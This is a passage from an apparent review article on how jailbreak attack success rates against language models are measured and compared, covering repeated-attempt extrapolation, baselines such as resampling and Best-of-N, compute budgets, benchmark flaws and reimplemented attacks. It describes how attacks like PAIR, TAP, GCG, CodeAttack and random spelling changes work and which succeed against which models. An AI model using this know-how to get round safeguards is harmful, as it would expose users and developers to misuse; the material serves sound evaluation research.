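where B is the beta function, which most statistics software includes. When α is 1, the formula reduces to N / (β + N). With β = 99, the mean chance is 1%, and 100 attempts give 100/199, or about 50%.

| Attempts per goal | Every goal has a 1% chance | Beta(1, 99) | Beta(0.1, 9.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% | 22% |
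| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 91% | 37% |

All three columns have the same one-shot success rate. Under Beta(1, 99), about 9% of the goals have a success chance below 0.1% per attempt, and these make up most of the goals still unbroken after 1,000 attempts. Under Beta(0.1, 9.9), a few goals are easy and most are very hard, so extra attempts soon add few successes.

The ranking of two attacks can therefore change as attempts increase. When Feng and colleagues attacked GPT-4.1-mini, a 2025 OpenAI model, random changes to the spelling of the request did worse on a single attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes. By 15 attempts the random changes did better, and by 1,000 they had succeeded on 93% of the goals, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM.

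None of this requires a model as long as the experiment recorded enough attempts. If a goal succeeded on k of M recorded attempts, the chance that a random selection of N of them includes a success is

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

where C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N items from M. For 3 successes in 100 attempts, the chance within 10 attempts is 27%. Averaging over the goals gives the whole curve up to M. The order of the attempts must not matter, so this works for repeated requests but not for PAIR, where each prompt depends on the last response.

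### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

The Beta model is meant to predict ASR for more attempts than the experiment made. The method, called SABER, finds the α and β that make the recorded numbers of successes most probable. When N is large, the share of goals still unbroken after N attempts shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α). The version that performed best therefore multiplies the share unbroken after n attempts by (n/N)^α to predict the share unbroken after N. If 30% of goals are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the prediction for 1,000 attempts is 30% × 0.1^0.4, or about 12% unbroken, which is an ASR of 88%.

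A larger α means faster growth. Feng and colleagues at one point write the opposite, which contradicts their own formula. The shortcut is also less accurate when β is large. For Beta(1, 99), it extrapolates from 50% success at 100 attempts to 95% at 1,000, but the exact figure is 91%. The paper gives a correction for large β and reports that common attacks usually have an α below 1 and a β below 2, where the correction hardly matters.

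To test SABER, Feng and colleagues ran three attacks on two target models with 159 HarmBench goals and scored the responses with two judges, giving 12 combinations. SABER used 100 attempts per goal to predict the success rate within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the 12 listed errors average 1.66.) The comparison method assumes that each goal's observed success rate is its true rate, and its average error was 12.04 points. It underestimates success within 1,000 attempts because it treats a goal with no successes in 100 attempts as impossible.

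Half of the 12 combinations ended above 97%, where a large error is unlikely. SABER still had the advantage on the other six, with an average error of about 2.5 points, compared with 17 for the simple method. Its worst prediction was 82.5% for a true figure of 88.6%. It was also reasonably accurate with fewer goals, with an average error of 2.9 points using only 40 of the 159.

The method can also estimate how many attempts an attacker would need to break 95% of the goals. Based on 200 attempts per goal, the three published estimates were 466, 382 and 197, compared with measured values of 484, 320 and 223.

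These tests compare a judge's verdicts with later verdicts from the same judge, so SABER predicts the judge's false successes along with the real ones. It can therefore predict the reported ASR well without accurately predicting how many goals an attacker would really achieve. The fitted α and β are also specific to one combination of attack, target, judge and goals.

### Goals that may never succeed

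Under a Beta distribution, every goal has some chance of being broken on each attempt, so enough attempts will eventually break them all. The data in *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did not show this pattern. The paper reports attacks on three open models protected by SAGE, a defence that has the target model assess a request before answering it. With 100 attempts at each of 100 goals, the attacks broke 67, 22 and 15 goals on the three models.

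Zhang and colleagues fitted a modified model in which some share of the goals has no chance of success and the success probabilities of the rest follow a Beta distribution. It predicted success rates of 55%, 19% and 9% for the same 100 attempts, well below the measured rates. Even its predictions for 1,000 attempts were slightly lower than the measured rates for 100, which is impossible if the attacker simply continues. They therefore drew no conclusion about larger attempt budgets.

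This is weaker evidence against SABER than it first appears. They fitted their model by matching averages and spread, which depend heavily on the easy goals, whereas SABER uses the likelihood of all the counts. SABER's preferred version also starts from the measured result, so it can't miss that result in the same way. Failing 100 times also doesn't establish that a goal is impossible, because if each attempt had a 3% chance of success, all 100 would still fail about 5% of the time.

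Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives a better reason to expect that some goals have practically no chance of success. They placed LlamaGuard-3 in front of Llama 3.1 8B, reworded each goal once as a code-completion task and sent that fixed prompt 100 times. The classifier let 10 goals through every time, blocked 86 every time and varied on four. If the filter always blocks a prompt, repeating it gains nothing and the attacker has to change it. This holds whatever a fit to other goals' successes predicts.

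### A drifting exponent

*Escaping Alignment* disputes SABER's other assumption, that the exponent α is fixed. It found that α rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 at several hundred, so unbroken goals became rarer at an increasing rate. The paper proposes a five-parameter model in which goals with a tiny chance of being broken are less common than a Beta distribution implies.

The test used 400 goals and up to 10,000 attempts on two small Qwen models. The five-parameter model's estimates of the share of unbroken goals were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the Beta model. The five-parameter model was still more accurate under a stricter judge, which matters because people agreed with only 14% of the main judge's harmful verdicts on one of the Qwen models.

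For most ASR comparisons, the difference between the two methods is small. On the smaller Qwen model, they were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts, and by the time their accuracy differed, fewer than one goal in a thousand remained unbroken. An ASR of 99.9% and one of 99.95% would lead to the same decision. The better method also used 30,000 responses per goal (300 to each of 100 altered prompts) to predict the result of 10,000 attempts, whereas SABER's main attraction is that it needs only 100 responses.

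The attack was also unusual because most of the experiments added random noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which requires white-box access. An appendix reports the same general pattern for random changes to the prompt's text.

According to the study, some curves appear to speed up suddenly at large budgets because the test set is finite. Eventually only one goal remains unbroken. From then on, the expected share of unbroken goals depends only on the chance of breaking that goal, and it falls exponentially. A reader could mistake this bend in the curve for a change in the target model, but with a larger test set it would appear at a larger budget.

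### Sending the same request again

To test whether a new attack beats repetition, one can give both the same number of calls to the target model and count the goals each achieves, with no need to extrapolate.

Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the 160 goals from *JailbreakRadar*, unchanged, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the goals. Llama 2 7B Chat is a 2023 model and was one of the most resistant in *JailbreakRadar*. The best attack in that study reached 88% on it with about as many attempts, and most of the others were below 60%.

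The 83% and the 88% come from different judges, so we can't tell from the five-point gap which method was better. The gap between 83% and 60% is harder to dismiss, although the goals were rather easy. In *JailbreakRadar*, 31% of them succeeded on this model when asked once, without any attack. The result also applies only to attackers who can set the temperature that high.

Nguyen and colleagues repeated each goal 100 times on the closely related Llama 2-7B and got a success rate of 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the judge. Any attack tested on this model with 100 attempts should do clearly better than the rate from the same judge.

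Repeating an attack helps only if something varies between attempts. In an early version of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues sent a fixed prompt to a model at temperature 0, where it always picks its most likely next word. Their 100 attempts were therefore nearly identical, with tiny differences caused by the server's arithmetic, although every stored response looked normal. After discovering the problem, they raised the temperature to 1.0 and reran all the experiments. They now recommend checking for it by dividing the number of distinct responses to each goal by the number of attempts. The result should be close to 1, unless a filter or the model itself keeps returning much the same refusal.

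### Best-of-N as a stronger baseline

Best-of-N jailbreaking, which Hughes and colleagues introduced in 2024, randomly changes the letters and capitalisation of the request. It needs no attacker model, and the result of one attempt doesn't affect the next. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend plain resampling as the minimum baseline for any attack that reports an any-of-K rate, and Best-of-N as a stronger one.

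Zhang and colleagues measured both on Llama 3.1 8B, along with a version in which a language model paraphrased the request before each attempt. The table shows how many of the 100 goals each one broke, with 100 attempts per goal.

| What the attacker sends | No added defence | SAGE | LlamaGuard-3 filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unchanged request | 52 | 7 | 5 |
| Best-of-N variations | 89 | 3 | 16 |
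| Paraphrases | 69 | not tested | 52 |

Without a defence, repetition alone broke about half of the goals, and random spelling changes broke a further 37. Best-of-N clearly lost its lead under SAGE, where the difference between 7 and 3 could easily be chance. Against the filter, paraphrasing worked much better than either method. Best-of-N is therefore a stronger baseline than plain resampling only in some settings. Both take little work to set up, so a study could reasonably report both.

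Even when an attack beats both baselines, part of its success may come from repeated attempts. On the undefended model, Best-of-N succeeded on 89 goals, although only 11% of its individual responses succeeded.

### A reversal that attempts can't explain

Unequal attempts don't explain every surprising comparison. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks and found that two of them, rewriting by the target model and DeepInception, swapped order when the protocol changed. Rewriting led by 64% to 32% under the first protocol but trailed by 16% to 66% under the changed one.

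Under the new protocol, rewriting's success rate fell 48 points while DeepInception's rose 34. Apart from chance, an any-of-K rate can only rise with more attempts and fall with fewer. The number of attempts alone could therefore explain both changes only if rewriting got far fewer attempts and DeepInception got far more.

Changing the judge can easily raise one method's measured success rate and lower another's, as Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of three judges showed. Changes to the prompts or to the target's settings could do the same. Finding the cause of such a reversal requires changing one part of the protocol at a time.

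### Equal numbers of target calls

He et al. test 11 attacks under the same limit on one part of the computation, the number of calls to the target model. Each attack gets at most 100 calls per goal and stops at its first success. Every tool that needs an attacker model uses Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and LlamaGuard 4, a safety classifier, determines what counts as a success. The targets are two Llama 3.1 models, OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models and GPT-4o.

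The next table shows their results for 200 HarmBench goals. When a goal doesn't fall, it counts as 100 calls in the last column.

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | Average of five targets | Average target calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.7% | 3.9 |
| CodeAttack, 8 templates | 95.5% | 89.0% | 90.7% | – |
| CipherChat, 5 templates | 84.5% | 96.0% | 88.5% | – |
| Best-of-N | 96.0% | 54.5% | 81.3% | 42.5 |
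| TAP | 91.5% | 85.0% | 70.3% | 40.3 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 96.0% | 63.0% | 65.9% | 48.8 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 92.0% | 72.5% | 61.7% | 51.2 |
| PAIR | 79.5% | 78.5% | 60.8% | 47.8 |
| GPTFuzz | 78.5% | 15.0% | 43.7% | 62.4 |
| AutoDAN | 29.5% | 29.5% | 27.7% | 80.4 |
| DeepInception, 8 templates | 56.5% | 34.0% | 24.1% | – |

On Llama 3.1 8B, Best-of-N's random spelling changes did better than PAIR and slightly better than TAP, so there is little sign that intelligent rewriting was worth the extra computation at 100 calls. On GPT-4o, with the same limit, PAIR broke 48 more goals than Best-of-N and TAP broke 61 more, so their search must have contributed something that repetition didn't. But on the gpt-oss models, released in 2025, Best-of-N reached 92% and 71%, far ahead of TAP's 58% and 22.5%, so the pattern isn't simply that newer or closed models require cleverer attacks.

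ReNeLLM's success can't come from many calls to the target model, because it needed fewer than four on average. CodeAttack, which presents the request as code to complete, also needed very few. On Llama 3.1 8B, one of its templates succeeded on 62% of the goals with the first call, a higher rate than PAIR or Best-of-N reached within ten. He and colleagues tried each fixed template only once, at temperature 0, so CodeAttack could use at most 8 of the 100 calls. Repeating its templates with some randomness might have raised its score.

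The judge may explain part of this ranking. Zhang and colleagues found that another safety classifier counted 70% of individual responses to a code-based attack on Llama 3.1 8B as successful, while a language model applying the HarmBench rubric counted 50%. If LlamaGuard 4 is similarly lenient, it would raise the scores of attacks that rely on code and need only a few calls. The small attacker model could also have weakened TAP and PAIR, whose original experiments used different attacker models. He and colleagues repeated their tests with Mistral-7B, but that model is no larger.

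Results can also differ between papers that allow the same average number of calls per goal. *TurboFuzzLLM* reported that GPTFuzz succeeded on 69% of 200 HarmBench goals against GPT-4o with 20,000 target calls, an average of 100 per goal. In the table above, GPTFuzz succeeds on only 15% with the same average allowance, benchmark and named target. The two papers used different judges and different models to mutate the templates. They also applied the limit differently, with one pooling 20,000 calls across all the goals and the other capping each goal at 100.

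### What a limit on target calls leaves out

Target calls are easy to count, even for a closed model, but they leave out everything the attacker does before sending a prompt.

ReNeLLM is the clearest case of an attack whose computation is understated by counting only calls to the target. It checks whether a rewritten request still looks harmful enough to be useful, and it may call the attacker model many times before it sends anything to the target. For this reason, He and colleagues record attacker calls separately. In a test on Llama 3.1 8B with goals from JailbreakBench, ReNeLLM generally needed the fewest target calls to reach a given success rate but many attacker calls, while PAIR and Rainbow Teaming needed more target calls and far fewer attacker calls. No tool that relied on an attacker model needed the fewest calls of both kinds.

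They then designed their own attack, ReCode, to do well on both. It combines one rewriting step with code-based framing and random changes. It reached 85% on GPT-5 within 20 target calls, using an average of 7.19 attacker calls per goal. GPT-4o judged this result with a different rubric, so ReCode doesn't belong in the ranking above.

The count also leaves out the hours and target calls spent inventing hand-written templates, such as CodeAttack's, and finding out that they worked. It is therefore accurate for someone who copies a published template, but too low for a team estimating how hard it would be to develop a new attack.

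### Equal computation

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, instead add up the arithmetic operations that every model in the attack performs. They estimate the cost of running a model once over a text as

2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

and count about twice as much for computing gradients. An attempt with a template needs one response from the target and one verdict from the judge. PAIR adds a call to the attacker model. Each step of GCG also needs a gradient and 128 trial suffixes, all of which the target model has to process, before it produces a single response.

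They allowed each attack ten steps per goal on the 200 HarmBench goals and repeated every run with ten random seeds. The template attack picks one of eight known tricks at random for each step. For each combination of attack and model, they report the average computation used per goal by the time the attack had succeeded on half of the goals. The next table gives this figure in trillions of operations, followed by the success rate after all ten steps.

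| Target model | Templates | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, after instruction training | 52.4; 50% | not reached; 42% | not reached; 31% |
| Tulu 3 8B, after preference training | 40.9; 67% | 79.9; 75% | 521.2; 52% |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 25.7; 90% | 72.4; 79% | 503.6; 54% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 8.2; 99% | 15.5; 99% | 20.0; 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.8; 94% | 38.9; 97% | 399.7; 73% |
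| Qwen3 4B | 21.2; 86% | 31.3; 98% | not reached; 36% |
| Qwen3 4B, with extra safety training | 24.5; 83% | 44.8; 75% | 189.0; 67% |

Templates reached a 50% success rate with the least computation on every model. But PAIR had a higher success rate than templates after ten steps on three models (Tulu 3 after preference training, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B). On those models, the better attack depends on whether the attacker wants to achieve half of the goals with the least computation or as many goals as possible.

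GCG appears to need a lot of computation, even though this test ran it for only 10 steps. Huang and colleagues gave it 500 in their comparison with Generation Exploitation. Its success rates here are therefore poor estimates of what it can do in a normal run, which would need even more computation. An attacker might save some of that computation by reusing suffixes optimised on a smaller model. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised suffixes on a small open model and used them on Qwen3 8B, where they succeeded on 15% of the goals.

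Measuring computation captures more of an attack's work than counting target calls, but it can make a large model look safer just because it is large. Reaching a 50% success rate with GCG took 20 times as much computation on Qwen2.5 7B as on the 0.5B version. The larger model has about 14 times as many parameters, so each step takes roughly 14 times as much computation even if the model is no better at refusing. This could explain most of the 20-fold difference. The target's size matters less for template attacks, where the judge uses much of the computation, and these attacks needed only 2.8 times as much on the larger model.

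The absolute figures also need checking. Ehghaghi and colleagues use a judge with 8 billion parameters and say it processes an average of 1,800 to 2,200 tokens per verdict. By their formula, one verdict would take at least 29 trillion operations, which is more than several of the totals they report for breaking half of the goals. If each verdict did take that much computation, the differences between the attacks would be smaller, because every step of every attack includes a verdict.

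Outsiders generally can't make the calculation for closed models, since companies rarely publish their models' parameter counts. A total also treats all computation alike. GCG tests its suffixes on a model the attacker controls, where no provider can notice them, while ten suspicious requests to a commercial service might be enough to lose an account. He and colleagues give this as a reason to count target calls instead.

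### Tokens and money

Tokens are easier to count than operations, and for any one model they are roughly proportional to computation. Unlike a count of calls, a token count also reflects the length of each prompt and answer. But a token takes far more computation in a large target model than in a small attacker model.

Measuring cost in dollars accounts for that difference, at least when the attacker pays for each model by the token. In Martignago and colleagues' comparison, PAPILLON used 3.8 times as many tokens as GPTFuzz but cost 5.7 times as much. Those costs cover only the supporting models, not the target, the computer that ran it or the researchers' time. Prices also change, so a result in dollars should include the date and the prices used to calculate it.

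Suppose, with invented figures, that one attack needs 4 target calls and 60 attacker calls per goal, while another needs 40 target calls and no attacker calls. If a target call costs 1 cent and an attacker call 0.02 cents, the first attack costs 5.2 cents per goal and the second 40. Against a small target that costs only 0.02 cents per call, the same calls cost about 1.3 cents for the first attack and 0.8 for the second, so the second becomes the cheaper one.

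## How far do results depend on test requests, settings and reimplementation?

Two teams can use the same judge and the same number of target calls and still get incomparable results because their test requests differ. Most teams take their requests from public test sets. AdvBench, which Zou and colleagues released in 2023, made it common to test models on large numbers of harmful instructions. Mazeika and colleagues built HarmBench in 2024 to compare automated attacks and defences. JailbreakBench, also from 2024, is meant to track attacks and defences over time. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as emphasising fixed test settings and attacks that other people can run.

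HarmBench has 400 text requests in seven categories of harm, but papers that test on it rarely use all 400. Zymet and colleagues used 400, He and colleagues 200, and Feng and colleagues 159. Maple and colleagues used 100, chosen to keep the categories in their original proportions, and Martignago and colleagues used 18. Some categories are easier to break than others, so the mix of categories alone can change the success rate.

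Near-duplicate goals make a test set effectively smaller. If 10 of 50 goals are rewordings of one request, an attack that works on that request can add 20 percentage points to its success rate from that request alone.

Researchers keep using old test sets partly so that they can compare new results with earlier ones. Fang and colleagues rebuilt 30 attacks and tested 23 of them on AdvBench and the other seven on JailbreakBench. They left out papers that reported results on neither.

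### Requests that break no rule

Some test goals labeled "harmful" turn out to be harmless. *JailbreakRadar*, by Chu and colleagues, uses 160 goals covering 16 kinds of misuse, based on the usage policies of five large companies. The share of goals that succeeded without any attack ranged from 31% on Llama 2 7B Chat to 52% on Vicuna 7B. In a few categories it was 80% or more.

Chouldechova and colleagues read the goals to find out whether a high unattacked rate meant that the models were unsafe. One goal in the adult content category asks for tips on using adult dating apps, which the companies' policies don't forbid under any reasonable reading. They also compared the ten goals about political activities with the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time of the study. Answering would clearly break the policy for one goal and clearly wouldn't for two. The other seven were borderline.

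Many of the borderline goals ask whether the model *can* do something forbidden, such as write campaign material for particular groups, without naming a campaign or a group. Llama 3 often replied with generic advice or asked for more details, and it treated one request as a marketing question. It refused outright only the goal that clearly broke the policy, so it arguably behaved quite well on these ten. These goals can't support Chu and colleagues' conclusion, based on success rates above 80%, that attacks could get GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to break OpenAI's ban on political activities.

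The close reading covers only one of 16 categories, and its seven borderline cases depend largely on whether general advice counts as "facilitating" a campaign, so it doesn't show that 90% of the whole test set is invalid. But even a moderate share of harmless goals distorts a comparison. Suppose 30% of the goals are harmless and two models answer all of those. On the rest, one model complies 10% of the time and the other 40%. Their measured success rates are 37% and 58%, so a fourfold difference in vulnerability looks like a difference of about 1.6 times. A model that sensibly answers harmless questions would also look less safe than one that refuses them.

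OpenAI has revised its usage policy several times since *JailbreakRadar* first appeared, so a goal that originally violated the policy may no longer do so.

### New goals, different winner

Another weakness of public goals is that developers can train on them. In *SoK*, a survey of jailbreaking with its own experiments, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such training explains why some newer models did better on HarmBench. They ran 13 attacks on ten models from 2023 to 2025, using 200 HarmBench goals. They then repeated the attacks on nine of the models with new goals, filtered to have little overlap with HarmBench. They seem to have used about 50 new goals, since nearly all the reported rates are multiples of 2%.

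The change of goals had a large effect on the comparison between GPTFuzz and PAIR. Averaging over the nine models gives:

| | HarmBench goals | New goals |
|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzz | 51% | 29% |
| PAIR | 50% | 58% |

The two tools look equal in the first column, but PAIR is twice as successful in the second. On DeepSeek-V3, GPTFuzz's success rate fell from 88.5% to 12%. Xu and colleagues don't discuss this change, and its cause is unclear. GPTFuzz's templates may have suited HarmBench's requests, or something may have differed between the runs. Some numbers also need checking, because GPTFuzz's result on Qwen2.5-7B with the new goals is 30% in one table and 78% in another. If we use the second table's figures for that model, PAIR still leads overall by 60% to 34%.

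ReNeLLM's success rate on Qwen2.5-Max changed just as abruptly, from 0% on the HarmBench goals to 66% on the new ones. This could be because the developer had trained the model heavily on HarmBench, or because the HarmBench run failed and the model returned errors. Distinguishing between these explanations would require checking the stored responses.

Xu and colleagues' main comparison was between two older models and two newer ones, o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Attack success rates were 40 percentage points lower for the newer pair on HarmBench and 36 points lower on the new goals, which suggests that most of the improvement carries over. It is less clear that newer models are safer in general. Across all nine models, attacks succeeded on 48% of the new goals for the older models and 43% for the newer ones. The gap was small because DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were as easy to break as Mistral-7B.

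They also fine-tuned the two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on HarmBench to see how much exposure alone would help. The average success rate reportedly fell by 28 points on HarmBench and 26 on the new goals. If so, training on a public test set makes a model refuse more widely, not just memorise the requests in the set. But the published results appear to contain a copying error, because the figures for the fine-tuned Mistral on HarmBench and the fine-tuned Qwen on the new goals are identical for all 13 attacks. Each of the two averages includes one of these columns, so at least one average is probably wrong.

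### The attack's own settings

Small changes to an attack's own settings can greatly affect its success rate. Maple and colleagues point out that in CodeAttack's original paper, success on Claude 2 rose from 24% to 74% when the code was in Go instead of Python. A team that tested only the Python version would have reported a much weaker attack.

Maple and colleagues call the ratio (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR the *Variant Sensitivity Measure*. It is 0 if every setting works equally well and approaches 1 if the best is far above the average. *Union coverage* is the share of goals that at least one setting breaks. Besides Mistral-7B, they tested a smaller model and a more resistant one.

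| Attack | Target model | Best setting | Mean | Sensitivity | Union coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, 9 settings | Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 0.425 | 88% |
| PAIR, 9 settings | Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 0.312 | 93% |
| Bijection learning, 36 settings | Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.803 | 100% |
| Bijection learning, 36 settings | Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.864 | 85% |
| Bijection learning, 36 settings | Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.842 | 43% |

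Accounting for sensitivity can reverse a comparison based on best rates. Maple and colleagues imagine one attack with a best rate of 80% and a sensitivity of 0.8, and another with a best rate of 50% and a sensitivity of 0.2. The first attack averages 16% and the second 40%, so the one with the lower best rate does much better at a typical setting.

But the sensitivity measure, like the average, depends on which settings the researchers include. The three PAIR settings with three rounds of revision together broke as many goals as all nine settings, so including the shorter runs only lowers the average. An attacker would have little reason to stop after one round unless calls were limited. Counting only the three-round settings reduces the sensitivity on Mistral-7B from 0.425 to 0.145.

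The bijection results have a more serious problem. Each setting specifies how many of the 26 letters the encoding leaves unchanged, and on all three models the best setting left all 26 unchanged, so the most successful version of the attack apparently didn't encode the request. Among the 30 settings that did change letters, the best success rates were 28% on Mistral-7B, 4% on Qwen3-0.6B and 8% on Llama 3.1 8B. Maple and colleagues don't report how often a plain request succeeded. Mistral-7B might have answered most of these requests anyway, in which case the 81% would be weak evidence that bijection learning works.

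Union coverage also gives the attack more attempts. The 36 bijection settings together produce 36 responses per goal, while the best setting alone produces one. On Qwen3-0.6B, the six settings that left the letters unchanged differed only in how many worked examples came before the request. The best of the six broke 52% of the goals, and together they broke 83%. Sending the best version six times might have done as well, provided the responses varied. Union coverage still describes well what someone who tries every setting can achieve.

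### Rebuilding an attack from its paper

To compare a new attack with an old one, researchers usually have to get the old one running first, and papers seldom describe every detail. Fang and colleagues automated this work with language-model agents. One reads the paper and writes a detailed plan, a second turns the plan into code, and a third checks the code line by line. The second and third repeat their steps until the code passes or they reach a limit. The finished attack is run against one target model per paper, with settings as close as possible to the paper's. The process took 28 minutes per attack on average.

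They rebuilt 30 attacks, 22 of them with the help of the original code. GPTFuzz isn't among them, but PAIR and TAP are.

| Attack | Target model | Published ASR | Rebuilt ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | GPT-4 | 62% | 64% |
| DeepInception | GPT-4 | 41.6% | 42% |
| TAP | GPT-4o | 94% | 86% |
| ReNeLLM | GPT-4 | 58.9% | 72.4% |
| SATA-MLM (hides key words for the model to fill in) | GPT-4o | 68% | 88% |
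| ISA (rewords the request to disguise its intent) | GPT-4.1 | 72% | 56% |

The success rates of the 30 rebuilt attacks averaged 0.26 points above the published rates, but differences in opposite directions cancel out in that average. Ignoring the sign, the typical gap was 5.7 points, and six attacks were off by more than ten.

The procedure also treated errors unevenly. When a rebuilt attack fell more than ten points short, another agent looked for the fault and repaired the code. Attacks that came out too strong got no such repair. Six attacks were repaired this way, and their average shortfall shrank from 16.2 points to 7.6. Without these repairs, the overall average difference would have been between one and two points below zero.

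A reimplemented attack that beats its published rate isn't a faithful copy either. SATA-MLM gained 20 points partly because the new code retried more persistently when a response was invalid or the model refused early. A team using the rebuilt version as a baseline for its own method would be comparing against a stronger and somewhat different attack than the original. Fang and colleagues also replaced some judges, using GPT-4o where three of the original papers had relied on people. When both the code and the judge have changed, a matching success rate is weaker evidence that the copy is faithful.

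Details missing from papers can greatly affect the success rate of a reimplemented attack. Fang and colleagues rebuilt five attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the original code as well. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it. The code added only 5 percentage points for EquaCode, which is mostly a fixed template, but almost 49 for GTA, a more complicated attack spread over several messages. The papers usually made the core idea clear but left out default values, output formats and longer background descriptions, which the code supplied. These five attacks included the ones with the largest gains over their published results, so the average effect on other attacks may be smaller.

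Even with the original code available, the reimplementation of ISA scored 16 points below the original result. Its logic matched the original, so the remaining possible causes were differences in message formatting, the limit on answer length and the wording of the judge's instructions.

Benchmarks with many attacks have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Xu et al. and He et al. both used 200 HarmBench goals and closely related 8-billion-parameter target models.

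| Attack | Xu and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | He and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 66% | 99% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 40% | 92% |
| PAIR | 37% | 79.5% |
| GPTFuzz | 23% | 78.5% |
| Best-of-N | 11% | 96% |

A difference between the two Llama versions, or a stricter judge, might lower every rate in the first column, but neither would easily explain why Best-of-N is last in one study and second in the other. Xu and colleagues kept each attack's original settings and ran every target at a temperature of 0.1, while He and colleagues allowed each attack up to 100 calls per goal. Best-of-N depends on varied attempts, so a low temperature could hurt it more than the other attacks, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

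Chance also affects results. Xu and colleagues had each attack produce ten prompts for each of 12 harmful questions. The ten prompts included both successes and failures for seven questions with GPTFuzz, nine with PAIR and all 12 with ReNeLLM. A single run is therefore weak evidence of whether an attack can succeed on a particular question.

The overall rate is steadier, because chance variation largely averages out over 200 goals. If PAIR's results on those 12 questions are typical, two runs on 200 goals should differ by about 4 percentage points. But Xu and colleagues list PAIR's rate on Mistral-7B with HarmBench goals as 79.5% in one table and 96% in another. That gap is too large to be chance, so either the setup changed or one of the figures is wrong.

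### What exactly was the target?

"GPT-4o" or "Mistral-7B" is an incomplete description of a target. The people running it may add a system prompt or a filter, and both can change which attack looks best. Xu and colleagues tested a system prompt that reminds the model to be safe and, separately, LlamaGuard as a filter. They report how far each defence reduced the success rate, and applying those reductions to the undefended rates gives approximately:

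| Target model | Attack | No defence | Safety reminder | LlamaGuard filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | PAIR | 79.5% | 67.5% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | GPTFuzz | 85% | 25% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | PAIR | 37% | 8% | 37% |
| Llama 3 8B | GPTFuzz | 23% | 1.5% | 1% |

On Mistral-7B without a defence, GPTFuzz does slightly better than PAIR. With the filter, GPTFuzz almost never works, probably because it doesn't disguise its goals and its prompts are easy to catch, while PAIR still succeeds on more than half of the goals. The safety reminder helps Llama 3 much more than Mistral-7B, and Xu and colleagues suggest that Mistral's safety training is too weak for a reminder to build on. So a safety prompt doesn't give a fixed level of protection either.

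Open models also need a chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the system, the user and the model. A company's interface normally adds this formatting, but someone running an open model may have to supply it. A mistake in the template can give the model input unlike anything in its safety training, and the tester may not notice because the answers still look normal. Maple and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark in which the chat template, system prompt and model size all materially affected success rates.

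The maximum length of an answer can also affect the measured success rate. Mazeika and colleagues found that measured success fell as target models wrote longer responses. Chouldechova and colleagues doubt that the attacks became less effective, because adding sentences to the end of a harmful answer seldom makes it harmless. They suspect that the judge makes different mistakes on long texts. If they are right, two studies with different length limits could report different success rates even though their targets revealed the same information.

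Switching off random sampling doesn't guarantee identical answers. Chouldechova and colleagues set Llama 2 to choose its most likely next word every time and sent the same prompt repeatedly. The answers occasionally differed by a few words, enough to change some verdicts. They think the cause was a low-precision number format and the way their software split the model across several graphics cards. They had first tried to run the original study's code unchanged, but its number format was unstable on their machines. These effects are small compared with the others in this section, and they arose with an open model on hardware the researchers controlled.

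Changing the target model can also change how attacks rank. Fang and colleagues ran all 30 rebuilt attacks on ten models, with AdvBench goals and GPT-4o as the judge. On GPT-4, attacks that revise their prompts in response to the target had an average success rate of 71.5%, compared with 45% for attacks that draw many samples and keep the best. On GPT-5.1, a 2025 model, the revising attacks averaged 27% and the sampling attacks 51%. TAP, which had scored 86% on GPT-4o in the earlier test, scored 0% on GPT-5.1. A newer attack, JAIL-CON-CIT, scored 94% on the same model, so testing with TAP alone would have made GPT-5.1 look immune when it wasn't.

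The same mistake is possible with a much larger set of attacks. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b looked the safest of the ten, with an average success rate of 9%. Fang and colleagues name only two attacks that did well against it, at 82% and 51%, and ReNeLLM isn't one of them. But ReNeLLM averaged 98.7% over He and colleagues' five targets, which included gpt-oss-120b, so it must have succeeded on at least 93% of the goals for that model. The two studies used different goals, judges and limits on attempts. Whichever of these explains the contradiction, gpt-oss-120b's rank as the safest of the ten depends on the test and may change under another one.

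A later team can download the same weights for an open model and vary these details one at a time. This is harder with a commercial model, because the company may update it without changing its name, alter a hidden system prompt, tighten a filter or withdraw the model. For example, GPTFuzz's seed templates worked much less often on ChatGPT in June 2023 than in March, and someone repeating the March test in June would have been attacking a different system.

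If the original researchers kept the responses, other people can judge them again, which may correct an inaccurate success rate. But once the tested version of the target model is gone, nobody can rerun an adaptive search such as PAIR or TAP on it to see what a longer search, another attacker model or a second attempt would have achieved.

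## Can the attack results in developers' safety reports be compared?

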